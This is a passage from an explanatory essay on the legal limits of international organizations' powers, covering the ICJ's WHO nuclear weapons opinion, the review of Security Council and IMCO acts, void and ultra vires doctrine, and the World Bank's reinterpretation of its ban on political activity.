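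The Court then turned to the principle of speciality, which it took from a 1927 opinion of its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. That case concerned the European Commission of the Danube, which a group of powers had founded in 1856 to make the mouths of the river navigable. They expected the work to take two years, but seventy years later the Commission was still regulating shipping, and Romania disputed its authority over one stretch of the river. The judges held that the Commission was "not a State, but an international institution with a special purpose". It had only the functions that its statute gave it, but it could exercise them in full unless the statute restricted it. This opinion, the classic statement of the speciality principle, upheld the Commission's powers. The principle therefore protects an organization's powers within its field as well as confining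 it to that field.

The judges also found that WHO had no implied power to ask its question. They repeated the strict rule from *Reparation for Injuries* and concluded that WHO's purposes did not necessarily imply a power to address the legality of nuclear weapons. WHO would have had a fair case if they had instead applied the Court's looser 1962 test, which asked whether an act was "appropriate" to a stated purpose.

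### The division of work in the UN system

The Court's other main argument was about WHO's place among other organizations. The Charter gives the UN general powers and links it to autonomous agencies for particular fields, such as health, labour or food. The judges concluded that WHO's responsibilities "are necessarily restricted to the sphere of public 'health'" and must not encroach on those of other parts of the UN system. Questions about the use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament belong to the UN itself.

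Without such a division, the judges added, the idea of a specialized agency would mean very little. Nuclear war would affect the work of nearly every agency. If that effect were enough to give an agency a say over the cause, the Food and Agriculture Organization could ask about nuclear weapons because fallout ruins crops, and UNESCO could ask because bombs destroy museums. By the same reasoning, each agency could take up almost any major political question.

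WHO's past practice did not help it either. Its earlier reports and resolutions had covered the health effects of nuclear weapons but never their legality. The 1993 resolution could not create a new practice on its own, especially since many members had opposed it. In 1962, by contrast, the Court had relied on years of budget resolutions.

Supporters of the request also argued that the Court should presume the resolution valid because the required majority had passed it. The judges answered that following the voting rules and staying within the organization's powers "are two separate issues", and that a correct vote cannot by itself make an ultra vires act valid. This is the most useful passage in the opinion for anyone drafting a purpose limit, because it means that an ordinary majority cannot waive the limit by voting for something the charter does not allow.

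### Dissents and criticism

The vote was eleven to three. The summary in the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* shows that all three dissenters thought the majority had misread the question. Judge Shahabuddeen took WHO to be asking only whether a member that used nuclear weapons would break its obligations under WHO's constitution, a question an organization surely may ask. Judge Oda, who voted with the majority, also thought that this part of the question could fall within WHO's activities, but he would still have refused to answer it. The majority held that WHO could not seek an interpretation of its constitution "in relation to matters outside the scope of its functions".

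Judge Weeramantry attacked the distinction between effects and legality. He argued that WHO could inquire into the legality of a drug that causes cancer, so it could do the same for a weapon that causes far more cancer, and that its strategy might depend on the answer. He also rejected the idea that UN agencies work in isolation from one another. Judge Koroma found the Court's refusal to answer inconsistent with its earlier decisions and wondered whether the majority had used jurisdiction to avoid an embarrassing question.

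The main scholarly criticism is similar. Akande (1998), in *The Competence of International Organizations and the Advisory Jurisdiction*, argues that an organization's implied powers cover actions that serve its purposes and would make it more effective. On this view, WHO could deal with the legality of nuclear weapons and other hazards, and the Court departed from its own case law. The criticism has considerable merit, because in 1949 and 1954 the judges inferred the UN's powers from what it had to accomplish, whereas in 1996 they looked for the subject in a list of functions.

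The opinion can be defended because the earlier cases concerned the UN, whose purposes are far wider than WHO's. *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (Bekker, 1997) treats speciality as a qualification of the general rule that an organization has the powers it needs for its functions. The need must relate to a task that belongs to the organization. The Permanent Court had applied similar reasoning in 1922, when it advised that the International Labour Organization (ILO) could regulate the working conditions of farm labourers but not methods of agricultural production, even though the two affect each other. It is also doubtful that WHO would have passed Akande's test, because an advisory opinion binds nobody and the route from a legal opinion to fewer nuclear casualties is long and speculative.

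The result seems easier to defend than some of the reasoning. Taken literally, the Court's reading of Article 2 would keep WHO from addressing the legality of any hazard. Yet WHO may propose health treaties, as it later did on tobacco, and to do so it needs to know the existing law. The argument from the UN system is narrower and better, because it bars WHO from addressing the legality of weapons but not the law on tobacco or medicines.

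### How strong the precedent is

The opinion shows that judges will sometimes enforce a purpose limit against the wishes of a majority, but the circumstances made enforcement unusually easy. The Court only had to decline WHO's request for an opinion, and that refusal needed no further enforcement. It did not have to annul a programme, recover money or order WHO to stop anything. In 1962, by contrast, the troops were already in the field, and ruling the spending invalid would have left the UN with debts that its members had no duty to cover.

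Refusing WHO's request also did little harm, because the Court answered the General Assembly's closely related question on the same day. It advised that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The campaigners therefore got their ruling, though through the General Assembly rather than WHO. Nobody can know whether the judges would have been as strict if WHO's request had been the only one before them. The Court has refused no other request for an advisory opinion.

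The International Court of Justice still uses this test. In 2023 the ILO's Governing Body asked it whether a 1948 labour convention protects the right to strike, a question that had divided workers and employers for years. In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the Court applied the three conditions from 1996 and found that the question "undoubtedly" fell within the ILO's activities, because it concerned one of the ILO's own fundamental conventions. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reported that the judges then held, by ten votes to four, that the convention does protect the right. An agency that asks about its own treaties will pass the test easily, so the case confirms the rule but doesn't show how firmly the Court would apply it in a harder case.

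### A list of functions and a broad aim

WHO's constitution contains a long list of functions and a broad aim, "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health". If it had contained only the aim, the request would have been much harder to refuse, because a clear legal prohibition might discourage the use of nuclear weapons, and avoiding nuclear war is good for health. The list let the judges ask which function the request belonged to. It also gave the Legal Counsel something definite to cite in 1992, before any judge was involved.

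A long list can also widen powers, as the independent objects in *Cotman v Brougham* did. Article 2 of WHO's constitution instead ties all 22 functions to one objective, as means of pursuing it. The last function, the power to take all necessary action, could easily have removed the restriction, since almost anything might be necessary for the health of all peoples. The Court did not read it that broadly, but another court might, so drafters who want a list to restrict an organization would be safer leaving such a clause out. WHO also lost because of the division of work within the UN system, which would have counted against it even with a shorter list. An organization outside that system would not face the same argument.

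### What WHO has done since

WHO has largely kept to the distinction between effects and legality. Its mandate to work on nuclear weapons and health expired in 2020, according to Peace and Health Blog's *We need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025), and members had to vote to restore it. The draft resolution, the World Health Assembly's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), called for WHO to update its old reports on health effects and did not mention legality. *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts* (Fletcher, 2025) reports that it passed by 84 votes to 14, with 28 abstentions. Britain objected that the study would duplicate other international bodies' work, and India doubted that WHO was the right forum. Both objections resemble the Court's argument about the division of work, but this time the members were asking for work that the 1996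 opinion expressly allows.

The Assembly's resolutions on Ukraine come closer to the limit the Court set. Devex's *Amid abstentions, support for Ukraine and rejection for Russia at WHA* reports that the first passed in 2022 by 88 votes to 12, with 53 abstentions. That resolution's title attributes the health emergency to "the Russian Federation's aggression", and the World Health Assembly's *Health emergency in Ukraine and refugee-receiving and -hosting countries* (2026) repeats the phrase. Aggression is a legal term for an unlawful use of force, and whether a use of force is unlawful is the kind of question the Court reserved for the UN. The UN General Assembly had already called the invasion aggression in March 2022, so WHO's members could say they were adopting the UN's judgment rather than making their own. No court has considered whether that is enough to keep the resolutions within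 WHO's powers.

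## Who decides whether an organization has exceeded its powers

The International Court of Justice ruled on WHO's powers in 1996 only because WHO had asked it for an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. If WHO had instead published its own report on the subject, no court would have had the power to withdraw it. Most international organizations can usually act without any court having the power to overturn their decisions, and the UN's founders deliberately chose this arrangement for the UN.

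### The decision at San Francisco

In 1945 the San Francisco conference, which finished drafting the UN Charter, debated who should settle disputes about its meaning. *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes* (Arsanjani, 2019) describes several Belgian proposals. One would have had UN organs that disagreed about the Charter refer the question to the International Court of Justice. Another would have given the General Assembly "sovereign competence" to interpret the text. A third would have let any state with a dispute before the Security Council ask the Court whether the Council was infringing the state's essential rights. If the Court found that it was, the Council would have had to reconsider or hand the dispute to the Assembly.

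The great powers opposed letting states challenge the Council. The Soviet delegate warned that the Council might become a defendant, and Britain feared that the Court would have to decide political questions. Britain and the United States added that the Charter already obliged the Council to respect the UN's purposes and principles. That was true, but Belgium's concern was who would decide whether the Council had met that obligation. Belgium withdrew the proposal, and its other two proposals also failed.

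The conference's legal committee explained that the Charter would not name an interpreter because each organ would inevitably interpret the parts that applied to its own work. Organs that disagreed could ask the Court for an opinion, appoint a committee of jurists or hold a joint conference, but none of these was required. An interpretation that was not "generally acceptable" would not be binding, and members who wanted a definitive answer could amend the Charter. According to the lawyer Louis Sohn, whom Arsanjani quotes, generally acceptable interpretations have since become binding in practice. General acceptance does not require unanimity, so a state's obligations can change over its objection and without an amendment.

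The International Court of Justice relied on this history in *Certain Expenses* when it left each organ to judge its own powers "in the first place at least". The phrase allows for a later judge but doesn't identify one. Judge Spender, who voted with the majority, warned that majority rule inside the UN may in practice allow it to act beyond its powers, according to the digest of the opinions in the case. He thought a court should disregard any extension of the Charter made this way.

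Arsanjani concludes that outside control over how organizations interpret their charters is in practice absent or ineffective, but she finds that organizations have been more cautious with provisions that specifically limit their powers. Drafters therefore have reason to write express prohibitions, even if nobody can enforce them in court.

### Five possible judges

Each organ first decides for itself whether it has exceeded its powers, but other bodies may still consider the question. These bodies differ in what they can do and in who can bring a question to them.

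| Judge | Powers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The organ itself | Interprets its own powers as part of its daily work, and can act at once | Judges its own case |
| The members | Can object, withhold money or cooperation, or amend the charter | The majority may have voted for the act, and a minority's right to refuse is disputed |
| The International Court of Justice, by advisory opinion | Can state the law with great authority | Needs a request from an authorized body, and its answer does not bind |
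| The organization's own court | Can annul acts if the charter gives it that power | Most organizations have no such court, or only a tribunal for staff disputes |
| National courts | Can refuse to give an act effect at home, as some have threatened to do with acts of the European Union | Cannot annul the act for other countries |

The World Bank's charter expressly makes the Bank's own board the judge of whether the Bank has acted within its powers. At the UN, a member that believes an organ has exceeded its powers must usually persuade a majority to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and that majority may well have supported the act. UN organs were slow to ask from the beginning, and the Australian delegate Evatt complained in the legal committee that many important questions had arisen without anyone consulting the Court. A member also cannot sue the UN at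 the Court, because only states can be parties to cases in which the Court gives binding judgments.

Members can agree to a stronger system. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, allows states to appeal to the Court against certain decisions of the organization's Council. *The Legal Validity of Ultra Vires Decisions of International Organizations* (Osieke, 1983) notes that an appeal suspends some of those decisions until the Court rules. Suspension is valuable because it prevents the organization from gaining by delay. Without it, an unlawful decision may have had most of its effect before anyone hears the case.

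### The maritime committee that left out Liberia

An advisory opinion can still work if the organization is willing to follow it. The best example concerns the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now called the International Maritime Organization. Its 1948 founding convention created a Maritime Safety Committee of fourteen states. The Assembly of all members elected these states from nations with "an important interest in maritime safety", and at least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations".

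The Assembly first held this election in January 1959. It had a list of members ranked by the tonnage on their shipping registers, with Liberia third and Panama eighth. Both were flags of convenience, countries where foreign owners registered ships to save on taxes and wages. The Assembly rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11, with 3 abstentions, and Panama by 14 to 9, with 5 abstentions.

The International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) sets out the debate over electing Liberia and Panama to the committee. Britain argued that the ships did not really belong to the two countries, and that neither could contribute much to maritime safety. The United States answered that the convention required the Assembly to elect the eight largest ship-owning nations automatically. It thought the committee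 could not leave out two countries with 15 per cent of the world's active fleet on their registers. After losing the vote, Liberia proposed that the Assembly ask the Court whether the committee's composition was lawful, and the Assembly agreed.

The Court found, by nine votes to five, that the committee's election did not comply with the treaty. The states defending the election had argued that the word "elected" implied a free choice. The judges replied that the word had to be read in context, and that the largest ship-owning nations had to be on the committee whether or not the Assembly wanted them. According to the Court's summary of the opinion, the Assembly also could not decide which nations were the largest without an objective test, because the guarantee of eight seats would then have no force. The Court accepted registered tonnage as the right test because it was certain, easy to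 apply and common in shipping practice.

The Assembly complied at its next session. It passed a resolution dissolving the committee and decided to set up a new one in line with the Court's reading (IMCO, *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion*, 1961). Liberia won a seat on the new committee, but Panama, which had apparently dropped out of the largest eight by then, did not. The resolution also "adopted and confirmed" everything the old committee had done since 1959.

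IMCO's members had much less at stake than the Soviet Union and France did after *Certain Expenses*, because complying meant changing the membership of a technical committee. The limit was also numerical, so the judges could check a ranking of fleets far more confidently than they could have judged, say, which eight countries cared most about safety at sea.

### Reviewing the Security Council

The Security Council is a much harder case, because it can order every UN member to impose sanctions. Judges have examined its decisions several times but have never established a general right to review them.

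The earliest of these cases concerned Namibia, then called South West Africa, which South Africa governed under a mandate from the League of Nations. In 1966 the General Assembly declared the mandate over because South Africa had violated it. In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal, and then asked the Court what the legal consequences were for other states. South Africa and France objected that the Assembly had acted ultra vires.

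In its *Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence* (1971), the International Court of Justice denied that it had any power of "judicial review or appeal" over the decisions of other UN organs, but said that, since states had raised objections, it would consider them as part of its reasoning. South Africa had argued that the League never had the power to revoke a mandate, so the UN could not have inherited that power. The Court answered that the law presumes a right to end any agreement after a serious breach, without the wrongdoer's consent. It rejected the other objections too, and held by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia immediately, though South Africa stayed until 1990.

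This was in effect judicial review, but it depended on the Council's request. In 1992 Libya sought a review that the Council had not requested. A bomb had destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, and an American grand jury had indicted two Libyans. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya relied on the Montreal Convention of 1971, which allows a state to submit such a case to its own prosecutors instead of extraditing the suspect. The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992) records that Libya filed its case against the United States on 3 March and asked the judges to forbid any coercion while the case continued. Libya also brought a parallel case against Britain.

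The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later, the Security Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. On 14 April the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions under Article 25 of the Charter, and under Article 103 their duties under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. Libya's rights under the Montreal Convention therefore could not protect it from the sanctions, at least for the moment.

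Franck (1992) compared the order with *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court let the president win but claimed the power to decide whether the government had obeyed the constitution. In his view, the Court had found the Council's action lawful rather than declining to examine it, and so had quietly kept the role of final arbiter. This reads a lot into a short order on interim measures that did not settle the legal effect of the Council's resolution. Judge Shahabuddeen, whom Franck quotes, asked whether the Council's powers had any limits and which body could determine them, but the Court did not answer. In 1998 it decided that it could hear the full case. Libya surrendered the suspects the next year for trial by a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, and the parties dropped the proceedings in 2003.

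A tribunal that the Council itself had created went further and reviewed whether a Council decision was lawful. The Council set up the tribunal in 1993 to try war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The first defendant to stand trial, the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić, argued that the Charter gave the Council no power to create a criminal court. The trial judges said they could not review the Council's decision. In October 1995 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber disagreed, reasoning that every court must be able to decide whether it has jurisdiction, and that a tribunal without a lawful foundation would have none. It held that the Council's powers were wide but not unlimited, and found the tribunal lawful under Article 41, which lets the Council take measures short of force. The article does not mention courts, but the judges read its list of measures as examples.

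The reasoning in *Tadić* is bolder than anything in the Lockerbie order, but it applies narrowly. The tribunal claimed only the power to decide whether it could try Tadić, so it could not have annulled an arms embargo. A ruling in his favor would also have ended the judges' own jobs. Even so, they gave a defendant the kind of hearing on the Council's powers that Belgium had wanted for states.

The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went against the Security Council in practice. In October 2001 a Council committee listed him among people it associated with al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the list. Kadi challenged the regulation, and in 2005 a lower EU court held that it could hardly examine the regulation without indirectly reviewing the Council's decisions, so it would check only for breaches of the most fundamental rules of international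 law.

On appeal in 2008, the EU's Court of Justice held that it had no authority over the UN resolution, but that the regulation, as an EU act, had to respect fundamental rights under EU law. Nobody had told Kadi the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent him a summary of the reasons and listed him again. The General Court annulled the new listing in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2013 because the EU authorities had not backed any of the allegations with evidence. By then the UN committee had removed him from its list.

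The Council's decision remained valid in international law throughout, and the Charter still required EU members to carry it out. The European judges could affect the outcome only because the UN cannot freeze a bank account itself. A court in this position can obstruct an organization that needs states to act for it, but it has much less power over one that carries out its decisions with its own staff and equipment.

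### Void and voidable acts

Suppose a treaty lets a fisheries commission set quotas only for tuna, and the commission votes to set one for sharks. If the shark quota is void, it never had any legal force. A crew that ignored it broke no rule, and a state that collected fines under it should repay them. If the quota is voidable, everyone must obey it until a competent body annuls it.

National legal systems and the EU can treat most defective official acts as voidable because they have courts to annul them. Bernsdorff's *Actos y decisiones que exceden las competencias de una organización internacional* points out that the treaties of the European Communities let their court hear actions for annulment, while the UN has nothing comparable. If an organization has no such court, treating a defective act as voidable leaves it valid for as long as the organization wants, and treating it as void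 leaves each member to decide for itself whether the act exists.

Lawyers disagree about whether an ultra vires act of an international organization can be void. Bernsdorff reports Osieke's view that it cannot, since no body exists to receive objections to such acts. Judge Morelli took the opposite position in *Certain Expenses*. He argued that it makes no sense to call an act voidable when nobody can annul it, so a UN act must be either fully valid or void from the start. To avoid throwing every disputed resolution into doubt, he treated a resolution as void only if it had a grave defect, such as failing to win the required majority or having nothing to do with the UN's purposes. Duke Pollard, whom Osieke quotes, likewise thought that a court only declares a status the act already has.

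Organizations mostly treat disputed acts as valid until somebody with authority says otherwise, and the Court's presumption of validity encourages them to. IMCO's 1961 resolution is harder to classify, because the old committee's measures did not need confirming if they were valid until the Assembly dissolved it, and under the strict rule in *Ashbury* nobody could have confirmed them if they were void. The Assembly avoided this theoretical problem by adopting the measures as its own. This was sensible for safety at sea, but it left more than two years of work by an unlawful committee in force unchanged.

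### May a member refuse to comply?

If an act can be void without a court ruling, a member may claim that it has no duty to obey. Lawyers call this the right of last resort. Its supporters argue that states consented to an organization with particular powers and never promised to obey it outside them. The scholar Dan Ciobanu, whom Osieke quotes, thought that UN members already have this right and can use it to correct an organ's errors about its own competence. A UN special committee likewise reported that a member might refuse to carry out a decision it strongly felt to be unconstitutional.

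The text of the Charter gives this argument some support. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Those words may mean that members must obey only decisions that comply with the Charter, or they may describe how members must carry out every decision. Supporters also argue that refusal is sometimes the only check on an organ that judges its own powers.

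The main argument against a right to refuse decisions a state considers ultra vires is that it makes each state its own judge. A government that dislikes a decision can nearly always find a lawyer to call it ultra vires, and sanctions may fail if the target's largest trading partner opts out. The American lawyer Oscar Schachter, whom Bernsdorff quotes, objected that a state's self-interest cannot justify its interpretation to others. Refusal also favours powerful states, because a small state that defies the Security Council may face sanctions, while a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

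Bernsdorff accepts that a state judging its own obligations is open to much the same objection as an organ judging its own powers, but still sees refusal as a necessary check where no court exists. Osieke found no consensus that members have a right to refuse. Both positions are reasonable, and the best compromise is probably to limit refusal to the grave defects that Morelli described. The Universal Postal Union's expulsion of South Africa over apartheid in the 1970s came close to such a defect, because apartheid had nothing to do with the post and the union's constitution did not provide for expulsion. Members that rejected the expulsion had a strong legal case, whatever they thought of apartheid. The Soviet and French case against paying for peacekeeping was weaker, since the force in Egypt plainly served one of the UN's purposes.

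A refusal is also more convincing when many states join it. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its more than fifty members would stop applying the UN sanctions against Libya from September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. It argued that the sanctions resolutions violated the Charter. In August the two governments agreed to a trial in the Netherlands. They had other reasons to settle, including pressure from the victims' families, but the sanctions could not have worked well without Africa. Unlike a state that refuses alone, the African states could also appeal to the formula of 1945, because a reading of the Charter that more than a quarter of the UN's members openly reject is hard to call "generally acceptable".

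## The World Bank: a ban on politics and its reinterpretation

The World Bank lends to governments for development, and its charter forbids it to engage in politics. The charter also lets the Bank's own board decide what that ban means. The wording of the ban hasn't changed, but since 1990 the Bank's lawyers have interpreted it to allow the Bank to finance work on corruption, courts and policing.

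The Bank's main arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), dates from the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. Under Article IV, section 10 of the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the Bank and its officers "shall not interfere in the political affairs of any member", a member's "political character" must not influence their decisions, and "[o]nly economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions". The section therefore limits the Bank's reasons as well as its conduct, and most of the later disputes have been about its reasons.

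### Why the founders banned politics

Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's General Counsel from 1983 to 1998, traced the history of the clause in a memorandum dated 30 November 1990, now in the World Bank Group Archives' *PRDDR* file on governance. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury wrote in his early drafts that the Bank must "scrupulously avoid" political interference. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, added that it must act with strict impartiality. In a 1946 speech, Keynes imagined a bad fairy cursing the Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to "grow up politicians".

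The founders wanted members with very different political systems, and the ban assured a government that borrowing would not give its creditors a say in how it ruled. They also wanted private money, and expected the Bank mainly to guarantee or join in loans by private investors, who would care about repayment. In a paper of February 1944, the US Treasury accepted that a government might have good political reasons to lend to a friendly country, but said such a government should use its own funds rather than make the Bank or private investors bear the risk.

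The Treasury admitted that no set of rules could keep politics out completely, and that much would depend on the people in charge. Some of the other safeguards soon lapsed. Guarantees never became the Bank's main business. By 1990 the Bank had gone forty years without convening its Advisory Council, which was meant to represent banking, industry, labour and agriculture.

### Who interprets the ban

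When a member disagrees with the Bank about the meaning of the Articles, the 25 Executive Directors decide. They run the Bank's business on behalf of its members, and their votes are weighted largely by shareholding. A member that loses can appeal only to the Board of Governors, most of whom are finance ministers of the same governments. The General Counsel advises the Directors but cannot overrule them.

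Amending the Articles is much harder. The threshold is the same as at the IMF, and AIIB (2018), the law yearbook of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, notes that the United States has a veto. *Annex I FAQ Human Rights and MDBs*, a briefing on development banks, counts only three formal amendments to the IBRD's Articles, all technical, although the Bank's work has changed greatly since 1945. It was easier for members who wanted the Bank to do new things to go through its lawyers and Directors.

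### South Africa and Portugal

In the first big dispute over the clause, the Bank read it strictly. In the mid-1960s the UN General Assembly called on the Bank to stop lending to South Africa, because of apartheid, and to Portugal, which was fighting to keep its African colonies. The Bank refused, citing section 10 and its 1947 agreement with the UN, which leaves loans to the Bank's independent judgment.

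The UN's Legal Counsel read section 10 more narrowly. In his view, it barred the Bank from interfering in a member's internal politics and from discriminating against a government because of its political character, but not from considering whether a state had violated its basic obligations under the UN Charter. This is a fair reading of the words about interference and political character, but it gives little effect to the sentence that makes only economic considerations relevant.

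The Bank's one exception is that it has agreed to take account of binding Security Council sanctions, because these prevail over members' other treaty duties. General Assembly resolutions of the kind passed in the 1960s are only recommendations.

The Bank won the legal argument, but after 1967 it made no new loans to South Africa until apartheid had ended. The strict reading didn't reliably keep politics out of other decisions either. The Bank made no new loans to Chile under the socialist president Salvador Allende, from 1970 to 1973, and resumed lending soon after the military coup that overthrew him. It cited Chile's economic policies and creditworthiness, but critics suspected American pressure. Shihata conceded that political considerations may have influenced some of the Bank's decisions. He also reported that successive General Counsels thought the board had no legal remedy against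 a vote cast for unstated political motives.

### Shihata's opinion on governance

By 1990 the Bank was already heavily involved in its borrowers' policies. The Articles require it to lend for specific projects "except in special circumstances", and from 1980 it used that exception to make adjustment loans, which supported economic reforms instead of a particular dam or road. These loans made up about 18 per cent of IBRD lending in the 1980s. Some were conditional on governments cutting the civil service, reorganizing ministries or selling state companies.

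In 1989, a Bank study attributed Africa's economic problems to a crisis of governance, defining governance as "the exercise of political power to manage a nation's affairs". Some staff wanted the Bank to confront the issue directly, while others thought its credibility depended on staying out of politics.

Shihata answered by dividing governance in two. The Bank could deal with it in the sense of "good order", meaning rules that people know in advance and institutions that apply them, because investment depends on both. This covered reform of the civil service, commercial law and the courts, the auditing of public money, and budget procedures. The Bank could not deal with governance as the exercise of political power in general. A political event could still affect a loan, but only on strict conditions:

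- The event must have "direct and obvious" economic effects that are relevant to the Bank's work.
- Staff must establish those effects in each case by objective analysis, and not because a member has put pressure on them.
- The economic effect must be "preponderant", so a minor one does not turn a political question into an economic one.
- The Bank must weigh the effect impartially, treating members in similar economic circumstances alike.

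Suppose a government jails an opposition leader while the Bank is considering a loan for a new port. Under Shihata's tests, the arrest alone is irrelevant. If it sets off an uprising that makes construction impossible, the Bank can delay the loan. But it could not make the prisoner's release a condition of lending, because the economic effects are relevant to whether and how the Bank lends, not to how the country should be ruled.

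Shihata also said the Bank could not prefer a republic to a kingdom, favour a party, try to steer a borrower's foreign policy or carry political messages for donor governments. It could not require Western-style democracy either, and he noted that economies had grown quickly under many kinds of government. If members wanted the Bank to promote political reform, they would have to amend the Articles; otherwise the Bank would risk acting ultra vires. Earlier that year, forty countries had given the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development such a mandate by signing a charter that ties its work to multiparty democracy.

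This opinion was both permissive and restrictive. The World Bank's *Ibrahim F I Shihata* credits his opinions with opening the way to the Bank's work on legal and judicial reform. Yet he told the Directors that, despite their power to interpret the Articles, they could not correctly read a ban on political activities as permitting such activities. No court could have enforced this limit on the Directors.

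### Corruption, human rights and criminal justice

James Wolfensohn, who became the Bank's president in 1995, later recalled that the General Counsel had warned him not to mention corruption because it was political. In October 1996 he told the Bank's annual meeting that it had to deal with "the cancer of corruption". He presented corruption as an economic problem that diverts money from the poor to the rich, raises the cost of doing business and deters foreign investors. The Bank adopted an anti-corruption strategy in 1997. It now investigates fraud in the projects it finances, bars dishonest firms from its contracts and refers evidence to national prosecutors.

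The economic argument applied easily to corruption, because the Articles already required the Bank to make sure that borrowers spent its loans economically and for the agreed purpose, and a stolen loan meets neither requirement. But the same argument could extend beyond corruption. *Evolution in the Concept of Development* (2008), a study from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, traces the Bank's move from governance to corruption, and then to money laundering and criminal justice.

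In January 2006 the departing General Counsel, Roberto Dañino, gave the Bank's management a legal opinion on human rights. ESCR-Net's *World Bank, When Will It Be Human Rights First* calls it the most progressive internal interpretation of the Bank's human rights responsibilities so far. Dañino summarized his reasoning that October in *Development Outreach*, a Bank magazine. He argued that the Bank, like any lender, has to consider everything that might affect an investment, and that research had linked serious violations of civil and political rights to slower growth. He also thought the idea of interference had changed, since international law no longer treated human rights as a purely domestic matter. But he maintained that the Bank was not an enforcer, and that cutting off loans could inflict a "double punishment" on people whose government already mistreated them.

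Dañino's standard was much looser than Shihata's. Shihata required a direct and obvious effect, which staff had to establish case by case. Dañino saw no "stark distinction" between economic and political considerations, and would let the Bank consider any relevant information that "may have an impact" on its economic decisions. Almost anything a government does could meet that standard. A statistical link between rights and growth across many countries is also little help in predicting whether a particular arrest will affect a particular port.

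In 2012 the General Counsel, Anne-Marie Leroy, applied the economic argument to police, prosecutors and prisons. According to the World Bank's *Legal note on bank involvement in the criminal justice sector*, the Bank may work in this field if it has an "appropriate and objective economic rationale" and designs the work to avoid political interference. The rationale was that crime and violence hold back development, which is plainly true in many countries, but the police are also one of the main ways a government holds power. *Entering the Forbidden Zone*, a legal article from 2013, found the note unconvincing on both economic considerations and political interference. It suggested that the note's main purpose was to satisfy groups with different interests and preserve the myth that they all agreed on the Bank's mandate.

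Corruption, human rights and criminal justice all looked political, but in each case the Bank's leaders pointed to economic effects and concluded that the Bank could consider the subject. The test also weakened, from requiring a "preponderant" economic effect to requiring an "appropriate" rationale, much as the International Court of Justice had moved from "essential" to "appropriate" in its opinions on the UN's powers.

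### What changed in the lending

Dañino reported that infrastructure had fallen from 58 to 22 per cent of the Bank's portfolio in thirty years, while human development and law and institutional reform had reached 52 per cent of lending. These figures overstate the effect of the legal opinions, because human development includes schools and clinics, which the Bank could finance without reinterpreting section 10.

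The World Bank's *New Directions in Justice Reform* (2012) gives narrower figures. Since 1994 the Bank had put $850 million into 36 projects devoted entirely to justice reform, mostly to improve the courts. Over about two decades it had also financed 388 investment projects that spent at least a tenth of their money on law and justice. From a sample, the Bank estimated that only about 30 per cent of its projects with a legal component included significant reform of the justice system, as opposed to help with drafting laws. Lending for dedicated justice projects did not clearly rise after the Bank promised in 2007 to do more. The opinions had allowed the Bank to lend in this field, but borrowers still had to want the loans.

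### The halt in Uganda

In May 2023 Uganda adopted an Anti-Homosexuality Act that allows life imprisonment for same-sex acts and the death penalty in some cases. That August the Bank said the law contradicted its values and that it would propose no new public financing for Uganda until it had tested extra safeguards. President Yoweri Museveni accused the Bank of using money to make Ugandans abandon their faith, culture and sovereignty.

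The Bank appealed to its values, which are hard to call an economic consideration. It also said it wanted to protect sexual and gender minorities from exclusion in the projects it financed. This is a better argument under section 10, because a clinic can't treat patients who are afraid to visit it. Impartiality is also a difficulty, because the Bank kept lending to many other countries that criminalize same-sex relations, though few had penalties as severe.

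The Bank resumed lending in June 2025, with the law still in force. It said it was satisfied with the safeguards, which included outside monitoring and ways for people to report discrimination, and approved new projects for education, social protection and refugees. It had changed how its own projects worked without getting the law repealed, which fits section 10 better than the original halt did.

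By 2026 the Bank's relationship with Uganda looked close to normal. The Observer's *World Bank to lend Shs 23 trillion to Uganda* (2026) reported that the Bank planned to lend about $6 billion over ten years. In September allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) put the active portfolio at $4.6 billion and reported that a Bank official had complained about slow government approvals. The episode still had an effect elsewhere. In May 2026 Ghana's parliament passed a bill to punish people who identify as LGBTQ+. The finance ministry then warned that signing it could cost the country $3.8 billion in Bank financing, according to Africa Confidential's *Parliament's anti-LGBTQ law risks $3.8bn in World Bank financing* (2026).

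### American complaints about mission creep

Since 2025 the strongest pressure to narrow the Bank's work has come from the United States, its largest shareholder. In April 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "mission creep" had knocked the Bank and the IMF off course. He said the IMF spent too much time on climate change, gender and social issues. He wanted the Bank to finance all kinds of energy and stop lending to countries that no longer needed its loans. Two months later the Bank agreed to end its long-standing ban on financing nuclear power.

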